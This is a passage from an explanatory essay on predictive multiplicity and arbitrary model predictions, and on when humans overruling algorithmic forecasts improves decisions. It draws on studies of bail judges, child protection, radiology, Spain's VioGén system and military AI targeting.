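discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two models give different predictions for person i and 0 otherwise. In the lender's example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

The researchers applied these measures to predictions of rearrest, using datasets that included one from the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the COMPAS court score. On that dataset, they fitted their own models, which add up points for facts such as age and number of past offences. The best model was wrong 32.7% of the time. Among models within one percentage point of that error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets. In one on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people, so the choice of model could change the prediction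 for a much larger share of African Americans.

These figures are worst cases. Marx and colleagues searched exhaustively for models that would change as many predictions as possible, whereas a court's supplier would probably consider only a few. When they tried 1,100 models that an ordinary statistical package could produce, ambiguity fell to 10%, which is still one defendant in ten, and discrepancy fell to 7%.

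Models can also disagree more often where prediction is poor. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with error rates of 32.7% and 33.7% could disagree about as many as 66% of people, while two with error rates of 5% and 6% could disagree about 11% at most.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines how stable each person's prediction is. It uses a measure called self-consistency, which can be expressed as the chance that two models trained on different samples of the same size agree about a person. If 90% of such models predict no rearrest for one defendant, two picked at random agree about him 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the models split evenly on another defendant, two agree 50% of the time, as often as if each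 prediction were a coin toss.

Models can even reach the same decision for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares which inputs appear to have influenced models that made the same prediction, and calls these differences decision-basis multiplicity. For example, if two models reject the same borrower, the explanation for one might list missed payments and the explanation for the other might list debt. The study warns that attribution methods can't prove that the models work differently.

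### Models that differ only when conditions change

Equally accurate models sometimes give the same results on nearly all the cases a developer tests but different results on later cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when the data and the test of accuracy don't determine which of many models it should produce. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

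The researchers also used a standard formula for epidemics to show how the same data can lead to different forecasts. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to new infections per infected person per day, minus the rate of recovery. Suppose cases are growing at a rate of 0.15 a day. People might stay infectious for four days and infect 0.40 others a day (0.40 − 0.25), or stay infectious for ten days and infect 0.25 others a day (0.25 − 0.10). Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the formula implies that 8% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version and 23% in the second. A health minister who saw only one forecast might not know that the same data also supported the other.

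More early case counts wouldn't resolve this, because both versions fit them all. The minister's advisers would need different evidence, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

### Changes the vendor does not announce

A third cause is that the companies selling access to a model can change it without changing its name. A hospital or lender that uses a model over the internet usually requests it by name, and the vendor decides which version runs under that name. Graham and colleagues warn that "gpt-5.4" is only an alias, and that OpenAI can change the version behind it without notice. Their stability figures therefore apply to one set of runs that began on 21 April 2026, and someone who repeated the work later would probably get different numbers. They ran their main tests on one of Google's Gemma models, whose published parameters can't change this way.

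A version number helps only if it identifies exactly one model. Subramanian notes that a public leaderboard had ranked a preview of Jev 1.14, while the study tested the later general release, so two slightly different models may have had the same number.

A customer can watch for changes by sending the vendor the same test cases every week. She first needs to know how much the answers normally vary. If probabilities usually move by about 0.01 in either direction and one week nearly all of them rise by 0.05, the vendor has probably changed something. Fu and colleagues cite research that uses repeated queries in a similar way to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

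### What this does to a review

Suppose a borrower challenges a refusal six months later, and a reviewer wants to know whether the system treated her properly. What the reviewer can find out depends on the cause of the variation:

| Cause | Replaying the decision | Auditing the system | Appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Needs the original seed and suitable software | Each case needs several runs | A rerun can reverse the result by luck |
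| Server load | Needs software that fixes the order of addition | Matters mainly near a cut-off | Can reverse a borderline result |
| Choice of trained model | Works, since the same model gives the same answer | Testing that model alone won't reveal the problem | She could show that an equally accurate model would have approved her |
| New version | Impossible if the old version is gone | Earlier results may no longer apply | The reviewer may be testing a different model |

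The easiest remedy is to store the input, output, version and time of each forecast, as some laws already require. A reviewer can then see the forecast the loan officer saw, which a rerun today might not reproduce. For a language-model forecaster, the record should include the web pages it retrieved, because those can change too. The reviewer also needs an unchanged copy of the system to run repeatedly, to check whether it usually gives the same answer. Contracts can require the vendor to keep that copy available for as long as people can appeal.

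Rerunning a case on appeal needs a rule agreed in advance. If 31% of runs would approve a borrower and the lender keeps the best of three runs, she has a 67% chance of approval. A lender could likewise turn many approvals into refusals by rerunning only those cases. Averaging a fixed number of runs prevents either side from rerunning a case until it gets the result it wants.

Pinning the version and averaging do not help with predictive multiplicity, because a single fixed model keeps repeating its answer. The lender has to train other models and compare their predictions, but it may not need many. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models gave a good estimate of how many people would get conflicting predictions, close to a result based on about two million models. The set had to vary in both training data and how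 the models were built.

The lender could then refuse to automate the cases on which its models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that ambiguity is the share of cases the lender would have to set aside. With the 44% ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found for rearrest, judges would have to decide nearly half of all cases without a prediction, which might be a reason not to use the system at all. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead adjusts the models so that they disagree less, which loses some accuracy.

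### When spread is useful information

Forecasters sometimes create variation on purpose by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that people read together. The forecasts can come from different models or from one model with slightly different starting conditions. The repeated runs of a hurricane model, for example, differ in ways meant to reflect what forecasters don't know about the atmosphere, so their spread is evidence about the storm.

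A language model's forecasts for the same case vary between reruns because of sampling and rounding, so a patient whose forecasts range from 0.45 to 0.53 does not necessarily have a true risk in that range. A model can also give the same forecast in every run and still be unreliable. In the tests by Freyer and colleagues, Clef Flash and Decider V1.1 27B each returned the same probabilities in every run. Of the 13 models tested, Decider's probabilities were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Clef Flash's were the worst.

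A doctor or judge learns more from disagreement among separately trained models than from agreement. Disagreement shows that the data support more than one answer about the person being assessed. Models that agree may share a mistake if they were trained on the same records, as the hurricane forecasters knew when several AI models predicted that Isaias would go east.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

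A borrower is likely to feel wronged if she learns that the lender would have approved her using an equally accurate model. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas have described a "crisis of justifiability" in such cases, because the lender can't cite accuracy as its reason for choosing one model over the other. Marx and colleagues think people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They also suggest that decision makers consider giving these people the favourable prediction.

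Kathleen Creel, whose account of transparency appeared earlier, and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. In their view, the borrower can't object that the decision followed no rules, because a model follows rules. Nor can she object that the tool served the lender's aims badly, because the lender's duty to make money efficiently, if it has one, isn't owed to her. She does have a complaint if the lender broke a promise about its criteria or discriminated by race, but then the broken promise or the discrimination makes the decision wrong, not its arbitrariness. Creel and Hellman limit the argument to fields such as private hiring and lending, where nothing prescribes the criteria.

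Creel and Hellman are concerned about many organisations using the same model. In the past, someone rejected by one hiring manager for a silly reason could apply to another with different prejudices. If every employer uses the same screening software, the same quirk excludes that person everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and that an arbitrary feature of a model isn't one.

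Suppose 30% of the models in an equally accurate group would turn down a borrower who would in fact repay, and she applies to five lenders. If the lenders all use the same model from the group, there is a 30% chance that all five refuse her. If each lender picks its own model independently, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In both cases she gets 1.5 refusals on average and the lenders make the same number of mistakes, but independent choices spread those mistakes across more borrowers.

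Creel and Hellman therefore recommend using several good models and picking one at random for each decision. This would help less if the models were trained on the same data, since they would then tend to reject the same people. Creel and Hellman make this point about competing companies that train on the same public datasets.

Their argument is convincing for a shop hiring a cashier, but it doesn't easily apply to a court. A judge has a duty to decide on relevant grounds and to treat like cases alike, and a defendant has only one bail hearing. If he stays in jail because the court bought Rule A instead of Rule B, it does little for him that other courts use other rules. A public body that can take away someone's freedom or income plausibly owes that person a non-arbitrary decision, even if a private lender does not.

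### The case for open lotteries

When there are too few homes or hospital places, some people with equally good claims must go without. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that a lottery is often fairer than a ranking in these cases. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, for whom fairness requires respecting each person's claim to a good. When there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a real chance. A ranking gives the person just below the line no chance, even if her position depends on the random seed. The paper also argues for lotteries on practical grounds, because if all organisations keep choosing the same people, they never find out how well the others would have done.

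People's claims often differ in strength, so a lottery could give the last hospital bed to a patient who needs it less. An agency can avoid much of this problem by limiting the draw to cases that its models can't separate. With ten places to fill, it might give eight to applicants whom every good model ranks near the top and draw lots for the other two among four applicants on whom the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate and the four look equally deserving on all other evidence, the draw ignores no information the agency could have used. Lotteries make less sense where nothing is scarce. A court can release every defendant who deserves release, so drawing lots among the doubtful cases would only hide the lack of a reason to detain them.

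Random variation in a language model is a poor substitute for such a lottery. The people it affects don't know there is a draw, and nobody has chosen or published the odds. Rounding and sampling give the patient with a forecast of 0.49 a 31% chance of a call to the critical care team and a patient at 0.40 almost none, though no one decided that this was fair. An official could also rerun the system until it gave the answer he wanted. To hold a real lottery, an agency would have to announce who is in the draw and at what odds, and record the draw so that others can check it.

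## When overruling a forecast improves the decision

Hospitals and courts usually let people overrule a system's forecasts, hoping they will catch its mistakes. But people will also reject some correct forecasts. Whether their decisions are better than the system's depends on how many wrong forecasts and how many correct ones they reject.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 80% of cases, and a person working alone is right in 70%. They disagree in 30% of cases. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, which fixes the rest of the table:

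| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 60% | 20% |
| **Model wrong** | 10% | 10% |

Now the person sees the model's answer and may reverse it. In 10% of cases a reversal would replace a wrong answer with a right one, and in 20% it would do the opposite. If she makes a share h of the good reversals and a share f of the bad ones, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

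accuracy = 0.80 + 0.10h − 0.20f

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a forecaster working alone is right in 70%. In 20% of cases only the model is right, and in 10% only the forecaster is. Overruling the model is a good reversal when only she is right and a bad one when only the model is. Her overruling improves accuracy only if the share of possible good reversals she makes is more than twice the share of possible bad ones. If she makes 60% of the good reversals and 20% of the bad ones, accuracy rises to 82%. If she makes 40% of the bad ones instead, accuracy falls to 78%, even though she is still better than chance at telling the two apart. If she always prefers her own answer, she makes every reversal of both kinds and gets the 70% she would have got without the model.

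The bar moves with the overlap between the two sets of mistakes. Here the model is still right 80% of the time and the person 70%, but they disagree more or less often:

| Cases where they disagree | Only the model is right | Only the person is right | Overruling helps if | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | Never | 80% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | h > 3f | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | h > 2f | 90% |
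| 50% | 30% | 20% | h > 1.5f | 100% |

In the top row, the person makes every mistake the model makes, plus some of her own, so she has nothing to correct. A person whose errors are unlike the model's could correct more of its mistakes, but to identify them she usually needs private information, meaning something relevant that the model doesn't have. A nurse who knows that a patient has just climbed the stairs has a reason to discount the patient's fast pulse that won't lead her to reject other patients' scores.

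A person and a machine show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when someone can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. If her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, she needs only modest assurance that its forecasts are somewhat informative. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be better, or her judgement worse, before she can rely on a gain.

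On ForecastBench questions, the correlation between human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. That figure overstates how much people and the AI share mistakes. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, although neither has made a mistake. A second test avoids much of this problem because people and the AI had to forecast the size of effects in social science experiments, and the correlation there was 0.22. When the researchers told the AI to reason against the obvious answer, the correlation fell to −0.34. The AI's forecasts got worse, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a squared error about 6% lower than the human forecasts alone.

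### People and AI together, on average

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that found no reliable gain from adding explanations. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

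The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

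Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would make h high and f low when people know the subject. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Most of those AI systems were older than today's language models, so the same researchers built a meta-analysis that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes how AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors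 probably remain.

Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned those parts in advance. Neither finding establishes a cause, since experiments that divide up the work may differ in other ways.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study led from the University of Michigan, found the same loss in a business forecast. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs judged which of 30 technology ventures would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way. The researchers compared each ranking with the final totals using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. The best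 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Merging their rankings gave 0.67, which was lower than the model's score alone.

Nobody in this study overruled the model. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor's opinion affected where every venture ranked, including those the model had placed correctly. The result is a good argument against averaging a strong forecaster with a much weaker one, but it doesn't test whether an investor could have spotted a few of the model's errors. The researchers also identified the best model after the results were in, whereas an investment firm would have had to choose one beforehand. Rank correlation also doesn't measure everything an investor wants. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, yet its top five ventures raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the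 best investor's picks.

### Judges who overrule bail scores

American judges often see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

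It is hard to tell which of these reversals were right, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many of the kinds of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the lenient judges' cases to estimate what the detained defendants would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that the comparison measured whom the judge chose to release rather than how lenient she was.

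By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and overruled it about as often, but they seem to have made better use of information it left out, such as notes on a defendant's mental health. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The earlier arrest had almost no bearing on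 the next defendant's risk, so it led these judges to make more bad reversals but no more good ones.

A court that banned judges from overruling the forecast would therefore make better decisions on average, but it would lose its best ones. It could instead allow overruling only by judges whose past overrides had turned out well, if it had enough cases to identify them.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment and recommendation in about half of the hearings, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not, but the error rate hardly changed. Following the recommendation every time would have led to unnecessary cash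 bail more often, meaning that defendants would have had to deposit money with the court.

These results can both be true, because a score can rank defendants sensibly and still have a cut-off that is too harsh. In Dane County, the assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. That comparison therefore covered the strictness of the recommendations as well as the ranking of defendants, whereas Angelova's team had removed differences in strictness.

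The better choice also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was preferable only if they counted one unnecessary cash bail as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date after release on easier terms. The simple formula above treats both mistakes as equally bad, so a court that considers one worse has to weight each kind of reversal by the harm it causes or prevents.

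### Information that a score leaves out

Child protection workers did better than most of the judges, perhaps because they had more information that the system lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send an investigator. After introducing the tool, the county discovered and disclosed a fault that had fed some wrong inputs, often zeros, into the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how people respond to a faulty score.

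Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn down an investigation. Workers could notice a problem because they had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records. However, most of the errors were small, and the county hadn't planned the fault as an experiment, so the evidence is weaker than a trial's.

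*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in another American county, in a trial of 4,681 reports about families. Teams of about five workers could see the score for a randomly chosen set of these reports. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in that set, although the teams sent investigators to about the same share of families as before.

The teams didn't do this by investigating more of the children with high scores. The tool forecast whether a child would enter foster care within two years, while the team had to decide whether an investigation would help. A child can be at high risk in a family the agency already knows well, where another visit would achieve little, so a team may decline to investigate even when it thinks the forecast is right. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old records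 and left them more time to consider what had changed in the family.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score would have alone. They couldn't test this directly because letting the software decide was neither legal nor practical, so the estimate depends on their model of what would have happened.

In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to assess 324 past patients from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. For example, a radiologist worried by a shadow may count it twice if the AI reacts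 to the same shadow. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists stopped making these errors, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People deciding whether to overrule a system can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the system's output despite reason to reject it, which makes h too low. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, which makes f too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned cockpits, control rooms and diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth at the time. Algorithm aversion appears more in forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong.

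Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In one of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. People who haven't seen an algorithm fail may prefer its advice. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

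People's beliefs about a system's accuracy strongly affect whether they follow it, and those beliefs adjust slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy varied by task. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Their opinions also carried over between tasks, so someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher. A manager who has used a language model to correct her emails may therefore trust its sales forecasts more than she should.

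Language models add a difficulty of their own because their mistakes are written as fluently and confidently as their correct answers, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In an experiment reported in Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), executives forecast the price of Nvidia shares a month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. But everyone forecast the same price, so this result depends on a single outcome.

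Asking several AIs doesn't remove the problem. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people each make 50 predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second meeting. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Moving from one AI to three raised average accuracy on income from 70.6% to 73.7% and median accuracy on dating from 64% to 68%. It made no clear difference for reoffending, and five AIs were no better than three.

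The experiment also measured h and f almost directly, by recording how often people stuck to an answer that the majority of the AIs had contradicted. These are the results with three AIs:

| Task | Kept a right answer (h), AIs unanimous | Kept a wrong answer (f), AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer (h), one AI dissents | Kept a wrong answer (f), one AI dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 10% | 60% | 54% |
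| Reoffending | 42% | 46% | 75% | 69% |
| Dating | 32% | 41% | 65% | 63% |

When all three AIs wrongly contradicted participants about income, participants gave up their correct answers 79% of the time. A single dissenting AI made them much more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. In most rows h and f are close, so participants barely distinguished good advice from bad. They reacted mainly to how many AIs agreed, even though the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases.

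### Choosing which cases people decide

An organisation can let people overrule only the forecasts where they are likely to do better than the model. Suppose the model is right on 90% of 60 easier cases and 65% of 40 harder ones, which makes 80 right answers out of 100. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds would get only 70. If she takes over just the harder cases, the total rises to 82. But if she is right on only 60% of the harder cases, the total falls to 78. The model's uncertainty about a case is therefore not enough reason to pass it to a person, who may be even less accurate on such cases.

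Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. In the version David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, the system either answers or passes the case to a person. During training it is penalized for the mistakes of whichever one decides, so it learns to keep the cases where the model's expected penalty is lower. Training requires a record of people's decisions in many past cases with known outcomes, and it has to be redone if the staff or the model changes much.

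Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jim Winkens and colleagues tested a related method in 2023 on past breast scans from Britain, where two specialists normally read each scan. Their system decided when to accept an AI's result and when to defer to the specialists. On these old cases, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut the specialists' workload by 66%.

A Swedish trial tested a simpler division of labour with more than 80,000 women at screening. Kristina Lång, Viktoria Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023 that one radiologist read most scans in the AI group, and two read those with the highest risk score. This took 44% fewer readings than the usual two per scan, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the usual system. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so it's unclear from the trial how much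 of the benefit came from using the risk score to assign readers.

Another approach is to show people how uncertain each forecast is. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range that is guaranteed to contain the truth at least a chosen share of the time. Suppose a hospital forecasts how long patients will stay. It ranks the sizes of the model's errors for 99 past patients whom the model didn't train on, and the 90th smallest is three days. If a new patient resembles the others, the model's error for her is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is three days or less is at least 90%. A forecast of seven days then becomes a range of four to ten days.

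The guarantee holds on average across patients, so the ranges might cover 98% of routine cases and 60% of complicated ones. It no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the same method gives a set of plausible answers that is longer when the model is less certain. In a 2024 randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell, Yi Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with these sets than with sets of a fixed size that had the same coverage. In a study with 2,751 participants, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez found that, at least in an image recognition task, people gave more correct answers when they had to choose from the set than when they were free to overrule it with an answer outside the set.

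An easier method is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the forecast. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, in a study with 199 participants. People who were made to think first accepted less wrong advice than those who saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato, Shreya Chappidi and colleagues tested judging first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula, judging first raised both h and f, which would improve decisions where people are nearly as good as the model and worsen them where people are much worse.

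Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the forecast. Once the outcomes are known, a hospital can fill in the table at the start of this section with its own doctors' figures, calculate h and f, and see for which kinds of patients overruling has helped. A court could do this only for the defendants it released.

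## What people need in order to overrule a forecast

A police officer can have the right to overrule a forecast but no practical way to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, which Sarah Sterz and others proposed in 2024. The overseer needs the means to change the outcome and enough knowledge to tell when she should. She must also be in control of herself, which she can't be if she is exhausted, and she must want to do the job properly. Employers affect all four conditions through the time, information, authority and incentives they give their staff, and through how people's skills change once a machine does most of the work.

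### Minutes per case

How long a reviewer can spend on each case follows from the caseload:

minutes per case = (reviewers × hours × 60) / cases

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to forecast whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form of mostly yes/no questions, and a formula weights the answers to produce a risk level. That level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional phone calls to a round-the-clock guard. In some places one officer works with more than 100 victims, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. With 100 victims and 150 working hours a month, the officer has 90 minutes for each woman. In that time the officer has to check her risk level and also handle phone calls, visits and court hearings.

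People who review military targets may have far less time. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data to suggest targets and ways to strike them. The United States used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. The military struck fewer than that. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

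Checking 500 targets for half an hour each takes 250 hours, or about 21 people on 12-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 would take more than 200 people. The US military could supply that many people, so the pace alone doesn't prove nobody checked. But in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Maven's main contractor, Palantir, said one person had done the work on about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is five minutes per target. By Sankar's account, planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, or more than a week of one person's time per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and didn't say how many other people reviewed the targets.

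The military maintains that commanders make every final decision. A spokesman for US Central Command, quoted in NDTV's *Let AI Do It* (2026), said the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target. This is one soldier's experience, but it shows that a person can make the final decision without checking much.

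People also dispute whether Maven makes strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change too. At the end of March, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people, mostly children.

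### Knowing something the system doesn't

Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something the forecast doesn't already reflect. Child protection workers in Allegheny County can do this because they hear the caller's account. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if the county had followed its risk score alone, the shares of Black and white children whose families it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. Under the workers' decisions, they differed by 9 points. A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were better, but the workers said they had weighed the whole situation and allowed for things the score handled badly.

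Spanish officers sometimes know something that VioGén's form leaves out. In January 2026, ministry officials told El País that they planned to add attempted strangulation to the risk indicators (*El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026). They called it the main sign of lethal violence in cases that already involve physical violence. The ministry was still preparing the new protocol in December, and the next government will have to introduce it, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). Until then, an officer who hears that a man choked his wife has a good reason to raise her risk level.

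More often, the officer and the formula depend on the same interview. When Lobna Hemid reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022, she was tired and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the New York Times that nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Interviewing the neighbours might have given officers both better answers for the form and grounds to disagree with the result.

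### Permission in one direction

Authority to overrule a forecast can make decisions worse. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. She left with the lowest of VioGén's five risk ratings, and about a month later he killed her. The New York Times attributes the rating to the algorithm. But in del Pozo Pérez's (2023) account of what appears to be the same case, the algorithm produced a rating of "low", and the officers reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her.

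The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) abolished the lowest rating and no longer lets officers lower the automatic result. They can raise it if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. The rule makes sense because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a missed attack. But an officer can't correct an obvious false alarm until the next assessment, and patrols spent on it aren't available to anyone else.

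Raising a rating doesn't guarantee protection either. If the officer can't arrange the measures the higher rating requires, she has to refer the case to superiors who control staff and equipment. A judge is supposed to provide another check, but in Escarraman's case the judge refused a restraining order and cited the VioGén rating among the reasons, so an error at the police station carried over into court.

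### The price of disagreeing

People also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that a forecast is wrong. She will pay a penalty A if she accepts a wrong forecast and a penalty B if she overrules a right one. Her expected penalty is q × A if she accepts and (1 − q) × B if she overrules, so overruling is better for her only when:

q > B / (A + B)

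| Penalty for a wrong acceptance (A) | Penalty for a wrong reversal (B) | She overrules if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | Never |

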